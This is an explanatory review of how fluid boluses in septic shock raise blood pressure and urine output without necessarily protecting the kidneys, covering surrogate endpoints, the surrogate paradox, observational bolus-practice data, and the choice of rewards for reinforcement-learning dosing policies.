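# Short-term targets and long-term organ outcomes in intensive care, and how to set rewards for learned treatment policies

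## Blood pressure, urine output and policies learned from patient records

Intensive care units treat people whose organs are failing or may soon fail, including many with septic shock. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its organs. In septic shock, blood pressure also stays low, so the tissues may get too little blood. Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics and support the circulation with intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. They decide how much fluid and how much of these drugs to give from hour to hour, based largely on blood pressure and urine output.

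Blood pressure and urine output matter because they may predict how a patient will do later. Patients want to leave hospital alive and with working kidneys, and good blood pressure at one moment doesn't guarantee either. Researchers have begun to train computer programs on hospital records to recommend doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs. These programs need a formula that sets how much the short-term measurements and the later outcomes each count, whereas a doctor can weigh them informally.

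### One day in septic shock

Suppose a 58-year-old woman weighing 70 kg arrives at hospital with pneumonia and septic shock. Over the first three hours she receives 2.1 litres of salt solution, or 30 ml per kilogram. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international sepsis guideline (Prescott et al., 2026), suggests at least this much for adults in her condition, based on evidence graded as low in certainty. Her blood pressure recovers and she moves to intensive care.

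At ten in the morning the patient's mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average over a heartbeat, falls to 58 mm Hg. The guideline's initial target is 65, or 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 and over. She has passed 20 ml of urine in the past hour. Doctors usually define oliguria, or low urine output, as less than 0.5 ml per kilogram per hour, which for her is 35 ml an hour. The doctor orders a fluid bolus, a volume of intravenous fluid (typically 250 to 1,000 ml) given quickly to raise blood flow or pressure. She receives 500 ml over 15 minutes. Her MAP is 67 by half past ten and she passes 40 ml of urine in the next hour, so everyone at the bedside sees the treatment as having worked.

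At three in the afternoon her MAP is 59 and her urine output is down to 25 ml an hour. The doctor could give another fluid bolus, start a drug to raise her blood pressure, do both, or hold off and look for another cause. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital, for adults who have had 30 ml/kg of fluid and still show signs of poor blood flow.

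Suppose she gets another 500 ml, and then another at nine in the evening when the same thing happens. By midnight she has received 3.6 litres. If she has passed 600 ml of urine and we ignore smaller losses, 3 litres remain in her body, a little over 4% of her weight. Clinicians call this accumulation fluid overload and often express it as a percentage of body weight. Each bolus was a reasonable response to her measurements at the time, but the monitor can't show whether the three together helped her kidneys.

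### What pressure and urine output indicate

MAP is a proxy for the pressure that drives blood through the organs. The brain and kidneys can keep their blood flow steady as pressure varies, but only within limits. When MAP drops below roughly 60 mm Hg, blood flow to the organs falls with it, according to the *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* guideline. This is a reason not to leave the woman's MAP at 58.

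Pressure is still not flow. To a good approximation,

MAP = cardiac output × vascular resistance

where cardiac output is the volume of blood the heart pumps each minute, and resistance depends mostly on how narrow the small arteries are. Fluid acts on cardiac output. It fills the veins, more blood returns to the heart, and the heart ejects more with each beat, provided it has the reserve to do so. The effect often fades as fluid leaks out of the vessels into the tissues. A vasopressor acts mainly on resistance, by narrowing the vessels; norepinephrine is the usual first choice. Two patients with a MAP of 65 can therefore have quite different amounts of blood reaching their kidneys. The guideline suggests a bolus first and a vasopressor if the pressure stays low, but grades the evidence for that order as very low in certainty, and allows both at once when the patient is unstable.

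Urine output is harder to interpret. Vincent, Ferguson and colleagues (2020), in *The clinical relevance of oliguria in the critically ill patient*, point out that it can fall as a normal response to pain or loss of circulating volume, either of which triggers nerves and hormones that make the kidneys retain salt and water. It can also fall because the kidneys are getting too little blood or are already damaged. Giving more fluid is the obvious remedy for lost volume, but it is much less clear that it helps a damaged kidney.

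The data come from 8,292 adults admitted to intensive care units around the world in May 2012. About a quarter had oliguria on the first day, and 26.8% of these patients died in the unit, compared with 11.5% of the rest. After adjustment for age, severity of illness and many other factors, early oliguria was weakly associated with death (odds ratio 1.14, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.34). The duration of oliguria seemed to matter more. Mortality in the unit was 7.1% among patients whose oliguria resolved within 48 hours after the first day and 28.9% among those whose oliguria persisted or was present again at the end of the stay.

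The 7.1% looks better than the figure for patients who had no oliguria, but part of the difference is probably an artefact. The duration analysis included only patients with a second day's measurement, and more than a third of the oliguric patients without one died in the unit. Even so, a few hours of low urine output are weak evidence of lasting harm, though they aren't safe to ignore. Blood tests can be normal just after the kidneys are hurt, and a drop in urine may be the only sign, according to *Acute Kidney Injury* (2026) in the medical reference work StatPearls.

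### Hours, days and months

Pressure and urine output change within minutes or hours. Organ damage shows itself over days. Acute kidney injury (AKI) is a sudden loss of kidney function, and clinicians detect it chiefly through creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less. The 2012 definition from KDIGO, an international body that writes kidney guidelines, requires one of the following, as the review *Renal Replacement Techniques in Septic Shock* sets it out:

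- a rise in creatinine of at least 0.3 mg/dl within 48 hours
- a rise to at least 1.5 times the patient's baseline within seven days
- urine output below 0.5 ml/kg per hour for six hours

The same review reports that 41% to 64% of patients with septic shock have AKI by these criteria. The urine output criterion deserves some caution, because a treatment that raises output above the threshold can prevent the diagnosis without improving filtration.

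Sepsis can injure the kidneys by reducing their blood supply and by causing inflammation inside them, and some of the drugs that patients need are also toxic to the kidneys. *Current Status and Future Prospects of Research on Sepsis-Related Acute Kidney Injury* distinguishes an early form, which arises within 48 hours of the sepsis diagnosis, from a late form, which arises between then and day seven. If the woman's creatinine first rises on the fourth day, her doctors will have trouble linking it to any particular bolus given on the first day.

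Intensive care units use the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) to follow several organs at once. It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems (brain, lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys and blood clotting), so the total runs from 0 to 24, and higher is worse. Its designers meant it to describe organ dysfunction, not to predict death (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025, *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*), but higher scores are still associated with a higher risk of death. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) tested a revised version on data from intensive care units in nine countries and found that each extra point was associated with about 38% higher odds of dying in the unit.

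Some treatments count toward the SOFA score, which matters when the score is used as a target. In the revised version, a patient with a MAP of 70 or more and no vasopressor gets 0 points for circulation. A MAP below 70 without a vasopressor scores 1, and any vasopressor scores at least 2. Fluid adds no points. Raising the woman's MAP from 58 to 70 with boluses would therefore lower her score by a point, while raising it to 70 with norepinephrine would add at least a point. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, note that a low dose of norepinephrine scores 3 points on the original 1996 version and only 2 on the new one.

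Other outcomes take months to appear. Injured kidney tissue can repair itself, and many patients regain most of their kidney function over several weeks, but others are left with scarred kidneys. KDIGO's *Acute Kidney Injury* page describes a draft guideline that treats injury, recovery and the risk of chronic kidney disease as a continuum. *Translating the pathophysiology of sepsis-associated acute kidney injury*, a review, reports that nearly a quarter of patients with AKI from sepsis need renal replacement therapy, meaning dialysis or a similar treatment. Survivors have three times the usual risk of chronic kidney disease or kidney failure. Three-year mortality is 44%, compared with 28% among patients whose kidneys recovered.

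Trials often combine these late results into one measure, major adverse kidney events by day 90 (MAKE90). A patient has an event if she has died, is on dialysis or has a lasting loss of kidney function. This is far closer to what she cares about than a MAP of 67. But the result isn't known until three months after the bolus, and it counts a death the same as a lasting loss of kidney function.

### The same day as a learning problem

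Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with sequences of decisions whose effects build up over time. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, use sepsis as their main example, since each dose affects both the patient's later health and the choices that remain open. The standard mathematical description is a Markov decision process. Cut the woman's stay into steps of, say, four hours. The parts are then:

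- The *state*, s: what the system has on record about her at the start of a step, such as MAP, urine output, creatinine, age, the treatment so far, and lactate (a substance that often builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen).
- The *action*, a: the treatment during that step, for instance 500 ml of fluid and no norepinephrine.
- The *transition probabilities*, P(s′ | s, a): how likely each next state s′ is after that action. Nobody knows these, and the records contain only samples of them.
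- The *reward*, r: a number for what happened in the step. The *reward function* is the rule that produces it.
- The *discount factor*, γ: a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay.

A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions. The woman's doctor follows one too, though nobody has written it down. For a stay of n steps the *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards,

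G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. When γ is close to 1, a death weeks away keeps most of its weight. When γ is much smaller, that death hardly counts against a good pressure this afternoon.

The Markov assumption is that the state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. At nine in the evening the woman's MAP and urine output are much as they were at ten in the morning, but she has received another litre of fluid and been ill for eleven more hours. If the designers leave the running total of fluid out of the state, the system may be unable to distinguish the two times, in which case it will recommend the same dose for both.

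The choice of reward changes what counts as good treatment. If each step that ends with a MAP of at least 65 earns one point, the morning bolus scores at once, a heavy dose of norepinephrine would score just as well, and the three litres in her tissues carry no penalty. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a system given only blood pressure targets could do long-term harm through excessive vasopressor doses. A terminal reward could instead give +100 if she survives, −100 if she dies, and zero at every earlier step. The AI Clinician, a sepsis system from 2018, learned from a reward of this kind. This score reflects an outcome she would care about, but the algorithm has to work out from a single number which of her many doses helped. Designers can also add intermediate rewards at each step for changes in MAP, lactate or SOFA, which speed up learning but make the score depend on short-term measurements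 again.

### Learning from patients already treated

Developers use stored patient records to train programs that choose doses for septic shock, because no hospital could let a program learn by trial and error on patients, as a chess program can by losing a very large number of games. Randomised trials do experiment on patients, but they compare a few strategies that doctors already think defensible, under ethical oversight, rather than trying every dose in every state.

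Zhu and colleagues used three large databases of this sort: MIMIC-IV, from a single academic centre in the United States; eICU, from 208 American hospitals; and AmsterdamUMCdb, from the Netherlands. The records contain many hourly measurements but less information about later outcomes. For the Amsterdam patients, the researchers had data on deaths in intensive care but not on all deaths in hospital. A developer who wants to reward good kidney function at 90 days may not have the data to compute it.

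The records also reflect doctors' judgement. Sicker patients tend to get fluid earlier and to die more often, so fluid can look harmful merely because of who received it. Researchers call this error confounding by indication.

Checking a finished policy is hard for a related reason, since no patient has yet received it. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from the records of patients whose doctors followed another. Most methods give weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends, and the number of such patients falls quickly with each treatment step. If doctors and policy agree at 80% of four-hour steps, and each step is independent, they agree throughout a three-day stay of 18 steps in 0.8¹⁸ of cases, which is under 2%. Gottesman and colleagues found that for one sepsis policy, a cohort of 3,855 patients gave an effective sample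 size of only a few dozen. They infer that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice. The records can therefore hardly be used to test a policy of giving much less fluid than any doctor in the database gave.

The woman's case raises two questions. The first is whether treatments that improve short-term measurements harm organs later. Her third bolus may have harmed her kidneys, helped them or made no difference, and we can't tell which from her chart alone. The second is whether developers should reward a learned policy for blood pressure an hour later, survival, kidney function at 90 days or some mixture of these. That depends a good deal on the answer to the first question. If correcting blood pressure reliably protected the kidneys, rewarding it would probably be enough. The weaker that link is, the more easily a policy can get a high return from patients who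 go on to do badly.

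## How a treatment can improve a measurement and still harm the patient

The woman's doctor had good reasons for wanting her blood pressure back at 65. *Normalizing physiological variables in acute illness* (Kavanagh and Meyer, 2005) lists several. Doctors learn intensive care as applied physiology. Measurements far from normal accompany severe illness, and patients whose measurements return towards normal usually recover. In a few situations, trials had suggested that correcting a measurement saves lives, as with tight control of blood glucose after heart surgery, though critics were already disputing those results in 2005.

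A measurement may return to normal because the patient is recovering, in which case normalising it with treatment won't necessarily make the patient recover. Kavanagh and Meyer give the example of a drug that blocks nitric oxide synthase, an enzyme whose product widens blood vessels. In a randomised trial in patients with septic shock, the drug raised blood pressure and reversed the shock but increased mortality.

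### Five reasons for caution

Kavanagh and Meyer identify five ways in which correcting a number can go wrong. The simplest is that the correction distracts clinicians from the underlying cause. A patient with an infected kidney behind a blocked ureter may look much better on fluid, vasopressors and a ventilator, but probably won't recover until someone drains the abscess. The equivalent mistake for the woman would be to keep giving her boluses while the wrong antibiotic fails to control her pneumonia.

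The treatment can also cause harm directly. Doctors used to transfuse mildly anaemic patients because more haemoglobin should carry more oxygen to the tissues. When researchers measured oxygen consumption directly in patients with sepsis, transfusion didn't raise it. A later trial found no overall benefit from transfusion and a possible increase in deaths in a subgroup. Hydroxyethyl starch, a synthetic fluid that later trials linked to greater use of dialysis, is a closer parallel to the woman's boluses.

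Sometimes the abnormal value protects the patient. An injured person who is still bleeding loses less blood when blood pressure is low, and in one trial of trauma patients with low blood pressure, delaying fluid improved survival. Kavanagh and Meyer don't recommend long or severe hypotension on this basis. Marini (2017), in *Time-sensitive therapeutics*, goes further and argues that rigid blood pressure targets interfere with the body's adaptation to illness. This is more an opinion than a finding, and Marini accepts that the body's response to an overwhelming illness can be destructive.

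A fourth danger is that the measurement is wrong and the patient's response to treatment seems to confirm it. Kavanagh and Meyer describe doctors who diagnosed septic shock and put a pressure catheter into a vein in the groin, mistaking it for an artery. A leaking heart valve had raised the venous pressure so much that it passed for a low arterial pressure. A vasoconstrictor raised the reading, which looked like success, but the drug was straining the patient's heart. The doctors discovered the mistake only after placing a second catheter.

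Finally, doctors carry treatments over from one illness to another, which Kavanagh and Meyer call the training effect. Hyperventilation lowers the pressure inside the skull and can rescue a patient whose brain is about to be forced out of place. Doctors then used it for less dangerous rises in pressure, and a trial of preventive hyperventilation after severe head injury found more long-term disability in the patients who received it. Fluid boluses may have a similar history. They replace the blood volume a bleeding patient has lost, but a patient with septic shock may have low blood pressure mainly because the blood vessels have widened.

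Kavanagh and Meyer acknowledge that they chose their examples to fit their argument, so we can't use the list to estimate how often such harm occurs. To see how fluid can cause it, one has to trace what happens to a bolus in the body.

### Where the fluid goes

A bolus is meant to raise blood pressure by making the heart pump more blood, but extra filling increases the heart's output only up to a point. Output rises after a bolus in only about half of patients with an unstable circulation, according to earlier research cited in *Duration of hemodynamic effects of crystalloids in patients with circulatory shock* (Nunes, Ladeira and colleagues, 2014).

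Nunes and colleagues followed 20 patients in shock, 14 of them with sepsis, who received 500 ml of salt solution over half an hour. In 13 patients, cardiac output adjusted for body size rose by more than 15%. Their average rose from 2.84 to 3.57 litres per minute per square metre, but had fallen to 3.06 an hour after the infusion ended. In the other seven, output hardly changed, yet their MAP rose from 72 to 78 mm Hg. A doctor watching only MAP would have counted many of these seven as successes.

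The effect fades largely because the fluid leaves the bloodstream. Nunes and colleagues cite an experiment in which healthy volunteers received a litre of saline over an hour, and 68% of it had moved into the tissues by the end of the infusion. Sepsis probably makes this worse, since inflammation damages the glycocalyx, a thin layer on the inside of blood vessels that helps hold fluid in. Rapid infusion may damage it too. However, the 20 patients had been on vasopressors for a median of 25 hours and had accumulated about 7 litres of fluid, so the effect of an earlier bolus might last longer.

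In *Physiological changes after fluid bolus therapy in sepsis*, Glassford, Eastwood and Bellomo (2014) reviewed 33 studies and found a median rise in mean arterial pressure of 7 mm Hg just after a bolus and 3 mm Hg an hour later, although only three studies took the later measurement. None of the studies related these changes to patients' later outcomes.

Some of the rise would happen without fluid. Doctors give boluses when pressure is unusually low, and unusually low readings tend to be followed by higher ones. *Physiological changes after fluid bolus therapy in cardiac surgery patients* compared 3,572 boluses with matched moments when similar patients got none. MAP rose by more than 10% after 51.7% of the boluses and after 53.4% of the matched moments. These were heart surgery patients, and most probably did not have sepsis, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that the 500 ml of fluid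 caused all of the rise in the woman's MAP to 67 at half past ten.

### Pressure on both sides of the kidney

Blood flows through an organ because the pressure is higher where it enters than where it leaves. MAP covers only the first of these. For the other, doctors can use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, into which the kidneys drain. The difference is the mean perfusion pressure:

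mean perfusion pressure = MAP − CVP

Sato, Luthe and Nasu (2017), in *Blood pressure and acute kidney injury*, argue that this may be a better guide to protecting the kidneys than MAP alone. Suppose the woman's readings, all in mm Hg, were these:

| Time | MAP | CVP | MAP − CVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00, before the first bolus | 58 | 6 | 52 |
| 10:30, after it | 67 | 9 | 58 |
| Midnight, after three boluses | 66 | 14 | 52 |

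By midnight her mean arterial pressure is above target, but the pressure driving blood through her kidneys is the same as when the doctor first intervened. Healthy kidneys keep their blood flow steady at perfusion pressures between 60 and 100 mm Hg, according to *Low mean perfusion pressure is a risk factor for progression*, a study of patients with acute kidney injury. Critical illness can impair this control.

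High venous pressure also backs up into the kidney and raises the pressure around and inside the tubules, the fine tubes that collect the filtered fluid. *The expanding role of ultrasound in acute kidney injury* explains that this opposes filtration even when arterial inflow is nearly normal. Fluid that has leaked into the kidney raises the pressure further, because the organ swells inside a stiff capsule. Urine output also falls when surgeons inflate the abdomen with gas to operate, even though MAP stays the same. *Mediators of Regional Kidney Perfusion during Surgical Pneumo-Peritoneum Creation* attributes this partly to congested veins.

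A single bolus usually raises perfusion pressure for a while. Subtracting the median rise in CVP from the median rise in MAP in Glassford and colleagues gives a gain of about 4 mm Hg immediately (7 minus 3.2) and 1 mm Hg after an hour (3 minus 2). These estimates are rough because the medians come from different sets of patients. In the seven patients of Nunes and colleagues whose hearts didn't respond, MAP minus right atrial pressure rose from 64 to 68 mm Hg and was back at 65 an hour after the infusion. Perfusion pressure generally falls only if fluid accumulates, and even that may not be enough. The 20 patients in that study had accumulated 7 litres of fluid, yet their right atrial pressure averaged only 8 mm Hg before the bolus. The woman's CVP of 14 is more plausible if the right side of her heart is weak or a ventilator is raising the pressure in her chest.

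The kidney data are consistent with this but not conclusive. *Postoperative central venous pressure is associated with acute kidney injury*, a study of bypass surgery, found that AKI was associated with high CVP but not independently with mean blood pressure. However, a failing heart can cause both high CVP and AKI. *Determinants of acute kidney injury during high-power mechanical ventilation* reports that, in experiments on ventilated animals, perfusion pressure had the strongest association with the severity of kidney injury and with the kidney's water content.

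*Unintended consequences; fluid resuscitation worsens shock in an ovine model of endotoxemia* is a more direct test of fluid. Researchers gave 16 sheep a bacterial toxin, then treated some with vasopressors alone and the rest with vasopressors plus 40 ml/kg of saline. Fluid worsened the shock. The sheep had no infection to treat, so they are an imperfect stand-in for the woman, but the result is consistent with FEAST, a trial in which fluid boluses increased deaths among African children.

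MAP minus CVP is still not a safe target, because a large enough dose of norepinephrine would probably raise it too, even without helping the patient.

### Low urine output without a lack of fluid

Healthy kidneys filter about 180 litres of fluid a day, or 7.5 litres an hour, and return roughly 99% of it to the blood. The remaining 75 ml an hour becomes urine. If the kidneys return 99.67% instead, urine output drops to 25 ml an hour, the woman's rate at three in the afternoon, even though filtration has not changed.

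Antidiuretic hormone, which the body normally releases in response to pain or lost volume, can reduce urine output by making the kidneys reclaim more water. *Hemodynamically stable oliguric patients usually do not respond to fluid challenge* lists its release among the causes of oliguria that can be unrelated to kidney perfusion or damage. Healthy kidneys can clear a normal day's waste in about half a litre of concentrated urine, or about 20 ml an hour. Critically ill patients often need to produce more than this because they have more waste to clear and their kidneys concentrate urine less well. Even so, a few hours at 25 ml an hour doesn't necessarily mean the kidneys are failing.

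More fluid does not treat pain or inflammation, and the kidneys may retain it. In studies that preceded the pilot trial *Non-interventional follow-up versus fluid bolus in RESPONSE to oliguria*, relatively few patients made more urine after a bolus. Retained fluid may also congest the kidneys and reduce urine output further, in which case a doctor who treats every low reading with fluid will give still more.

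### When a measurement can stand in for an outcome

Because abnormal physiology goes with bad outcomes, it is tempting to suppose that correcting it will improve them, as Dianti, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Linking Acute Physiology to Outcomes in the ICU*, observe. Statisticians have worked out what else has to be true. A surrogate is a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters to the patient, and Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A test for a difference between treatments on the surrogate must also be a valid test for a difference on the true outcome. In practice this requires that

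λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

where λ is the death rate at time t, S is the history of the surrogate up to then, and x is the treatment. Once we know a patient's blood pressure history, knowing whether she got a bolus must tell us nothing further about her risk of death. The surrogate must also carry some information about that risk.

The criterion rules out any effect on death that bypasses the surrogate, so whether a surrogate meets it depends on which treatments we compare. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but hardly when comparing cholesterol drugs. By the same logic, MAP might be adequate for comparing two ways of giving norepinephrine but fail badly for comparing norepinephrine with fluid, which has different side effects. The criterion is also hard to verify, because a trial that finds no remaining effect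 of treatment after accounting for the surrogate may have been too small to detect one. The reporting guideline *CONSORT-Surrogate* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

"A correlate does not a surrogate make," wrote Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*. They distinguish four ways in which a surrogate can fail, and each has a counterpart in septic shock:

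- The surrogate isn't on the causal path to the outcome. Low MAP may be a sign of severe inflammation that is killing cells by other means.
- The disease harms the patient along several paths and the treatment affects only the one that runs through the surrogate. A bolus may raise MAP without treating the inflammation inside the kidneys.
- The treatment works along a path that the surrogate misses. The right antibiotic can save the woman's life without moving her MAP in the first hour.
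- The treatment has effects of its own, unrelated to the disease. Fluid can cause swelling and venous congestion.

Fleming and DeMets consider the last of these the most important. Their best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. People with abnormal rhythms in the heart's main chambers have almost four times the risk of cardiac death, and encainide and flecainide suppress these rhythms well. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took these drugs or a third one, moricizine, before anyone had tested whether they prolonged life. Among the heart attack survivors in the trial, 63 died on encainide or flecainide and 26 died in the matching placebo group.

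Milrinone is closer to the case of fluid because it improves cardiac output, but in patients with heart failure, 29% died on milrinone and 23% on placebo. Results for cholesterol were mixed. Across 50 trials of treatments that lowered it, deaths from coronary disease fell by 9% but other deaths rose by 24%, so total deaths rose by 1%. Simvastatin later lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. Lower cholesterol was therefore a good guide to survival with simvastatin but not with some of the other treatments, as Prentice's definition would lead us to expect.

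### The surrogate paradox in numbers

In the worst case, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox, the treatment improves the surrogate and patients with better surrogate values do better, yet the treatment still makes the outcome worse. An invented example shows how easily this can happen. Half of patients reach the target MAP without a bolus, and 70% reach it with one. Mortality is 20% among patients at target and 40% among those below it.

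| | At target | Below target | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bolus | 50% of patients, 20% die | 50% of patients, 40% die | 30% |
| Bolus, acting only through MAP | 70% of patients, 20% die | 30% of patients, 40% die | 26% |
| Bolus, with 6 points of added risk | 70% of patients, 26% die | 30% of patients, 46% die | 32% |

If the bolus affects survival only through MAP, it prevents 40 deaths per 1,000 patients, because it moves 20% of patients to target and reaching the target lowers mortality by 20 percentage points. If it also adds 6 percentage points to the risk of death by another route, such as congestion of the kidneys and lungs, it causes 20 more deaths per 1,000 than no bolus. The benefit and harm are equal when the added risk is 4 points.

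A doctor who gives every patient the bolus would have trouble noticing the harm. Her patients who reach the target pressure die much less often than those who don't (26% against 46%), so raising the pressure seems to save lives. She could see the harm only by comparing her patients with similar patients who got no bolus. A learning system rewarded for MAP alone would also choose the bolus, an error known as reward misspecification.

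*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together exclude the paradox. First, with or without the treatment, patients with better surrogate values must do at least as well as patients with worse ones. Second, the treatment must not worsen the surrogate at any level. Third, among patients with the same surrogate value, treated patients must do at least as well as untreated ones. The invented bolus meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because patients at target die more often with it (26%) than without it (20%).

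Besides harmful side effects, confounding can be a problem. Patients who stay below target may be sicker to begin with, so that only part of the 20-point gap is due to pressure. If half of it is, the bolus lowers risk by 2 points instead of 4, and 3 points of added risk would make it harmful overall. The bolus might also raise MAP mainly in patients whose organs were coping well at 60, and do little for those who needed higher pressure. A treatment can therefore do harm on average even if it raises the surrogate and a higher surrogate value is good for patients on average, as *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out.

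Group averages can also hide harm to individual patients. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives a counterexample in which Prentice's criterion holds for a whole group while the treatment harms some of its members. Fluid could plausibly do this by helping patients who have lost volume and hurting those with a weak right heart.

A surrogate that passes these checks in one study may not pass them in the next. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) consider a new trial that has measured only the surrogate. They take the relation between surrogate and outcome from an earlier trial, generate many slightly altered versions of it, and calculate how often the treatment would be harmful. If small alterations are enough to make it harmful, the surrogate result deserves little trust. For fluid, the relation could well differ between a patient's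 first bolus and her seventh.

### When low pressure is itself the danger

Doctors should still pay attention to the monitor. Kidney cells need oxygen, and they are injured or die when blood flow stays too low for too long. *Organ Crosstalk in Acute Kidney Injury*, a review that also warns about fluid overload, describes normal arterial pressure as critical for blood flow to the kidneys and reports that low pressure often means poor flow even in a patient who appears to have too much fluid. If the woman's MAP were 40 and her CVP 6, her perfusion pressure would be 34, far below the range in which even healthy kidneys can compensate.

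In the invented example, suppose instead that 80% of patients die if their MAP stays at 40 and 40% die if treatment corrects it. If a bolus corrects it in half of them, mortality falls from 80% to 60%. The same 6 points of added risk raise it to 66%, so the bolus is still well worth giving. The case for giving it is even stronger if the low pressure comes from bleeding or severe diarrhoea, because the fluid then replaces what the patient has lost.

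Urine output can still be useful to monitor because it can fall before creatinine rises, which may give doctors a chance to act in time, according to *Short-Term Reactions to Oliguria in Critically Ill Patients*. *Oliguria in critically ill patients* (Klein, Lehner and colleagues, 2018) reports that some studies link low urine output (oliguria) to higher mortality even when creatinine is normal. A low reading is a good reason to examine the patient, and fluid is one of several possible responses.

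Cases like the woman's, with a MAP of 58 or 59 and 25 ml of urine an hour, are hard because the benefit of a higher pressure is probably modest, and a few percentage points of added risk from other harms could cancel it. Several such harms are physiologically plausible, but physiology can't be used to determine whether they add 6 percentage points of risk, half a point or none.

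## What observational studies show about fluid boluses

In an observational study, researchers record what doctors do and how their patients fare, without assigning anyone a treatment. This works well for finding out what prompts a bolus and what happens to blood pressure afterwards, but much less well for finding out whether the fluid did harm, because doctors have reasons for choosing who gets it.

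### What prompts a bolus, and what follows

The best-known survey of bolus practice is FENICE, reported in *Fluid challenges in intensive care* (Cecconi, Hofer and colleagues, 2015). It covered 311 centres in 46 countries. Each centre took part for one week in April or May 2013 and entered up to 20 consecutive adults who received a bolus, meaning any fluid given in less than two hours. Centres excluded patients with obvious bleeding. The analysis includes 2,213 patients and one bolus for each, ideally the first.

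The median bolus was 500 ml over 24 minutes, much like the ones the woman received. About 27% of the patients had sepsis. Patients' measurements were often not far from normal. MAP averaged 70 mm Hg, although 41% of patients were on norepinephrine, and median urine output was 40 ml an hour. Over the previous 24 hours, patients had taken in a median of 2.7 litres more than they lost.

| Reason for the bolus | Share of boluses with a recorded reason |
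|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 58.7% |
| Low urine output | 18.0% |
| Reducing a vasopressor | 7.1% |
| High lactate | 6.2% |
| Low cardiac output | 3.0% |
| Mottled skin | 1.7% |
| Other measurements | about 5% |

High lactate and mottled skin are signs that the tissues may be short of blood. Together they prompted fewer than 8% of boluses, which Cecconi and colleagues find paradoxical because doctors give fluid to get more blood to the tissues. Smaller studies found similar priorities. In *An observational study of intensivists’ expectations and effects of fluid boluses*, low blood pressure was the main reason for 47% of the 77 boluses and low urine output for another 21%. In *Calibrated cardiac output monitoring versus standard care for fluid management*, a pilot trial with 114 boluses, doctors cited low blood pressure for 46% of boluses and did not assess the response to 43%.

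Doctors in FENICE usually did judge the response, and they judged most boluses a success. Of the successes, 67% rested at least partly on a rise in blood pressure and 38% on urine output. Only 11% rested on a measured rise in cardiac output. The judgement made almost no difference to what the doctors did next:

| Judged response | Patients | Received further fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,544 | 47.9% |
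| Uncertain | 189 | 52.4% |
| Negative | 429 | 49.4% |

A rough calculation from these counts suggests that the chance of further fluid was between 7 percentage points lower and 4 points higher after a positive response than after a negative one.

This is odd whether a bolus is meant as a test or a treatment. If it tests whether the patient's heart can use more fluid, doctors should give more mainly after a positive response. If it treats low pressure, they should stop once the pressure is back and do something further for the patients whose pressure stayed low. Some doctors may follow the first rule and others the second, and their decisions could cancel out in the totals. The equal percentages therefore don't prove that individual doctors ignored the response, but they suggest that the profession has no shared rule for when to stop.

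The simplest reading is that most doctors were targeting blood pressure itself, and fewer were targeting urine output. Cecconi and colleagues allow that doctors may instead use pressure as a rough stand-in for cardiac output because it is easier to measure. But doctors seldom used better options, such as raising the patient's legs. This moves blood towards the heart, so doctors can check before giving fluid whether cardiac output rises. They relied on this test for 11% of boluses. For 43% they used no measurement of the circulation to predict the response, and for 72% they set no safety limit, such as a CVP at which they would stop.

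The survey probably understates how often doctors test before giving fluid, because it leaves out patients who were tested and then not given any. Units also tended to record the first bolus, when they might not yet have had the equipment in place to measure blood flow. Cecconi and colleagues conclude that the practice seems arbitrary, which follows from their data, and that it could be harmful, which they accept is a guess. They report no deaths or kidney outcomes that could test whether it is harmful.

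*Fenice II*, a successor study from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, could fill part of this gap. It follows fluid treatment over the first five days in intensive care and relates it to mortality, organ dysfunction and changes in SOFA. More than 200 units took part, and Veeva's registry listing, *fluid challenge in intensive care the fenice ii study*, gives enrolment as 4,734 patients. Data entry closed on 31 December 2025, but the investigators don't appear to have published results as of early December 2026. The 2026 review *Fluids in sepsis* still uses the 2013 data to describe current practice.

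### What a bolus changes over the next few hours

Glassford and colleagues found that boluses in sepsis raised MAP slightly, but more than half of the rise was gone within an hour. Urine output didn't increase, according to the summary of that evidence in *Personalised fluid resuscitation in the ICU*. Fluid can leave the bloodstream very fast. *Fluid resuscitation in human sepsis* cites an animal model of sepsis in which only 0.6% of the bolus was still in the circulation after 20 minutes. That result is extreme, and applying the number to patients would be a mistake.

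Glassford and colleagues found no randomised trial that compared a fluid bolus with observation alone or with a vasopressor. Without such a comparison, we cannot tell how much of the rise in MAP the fluid caused.

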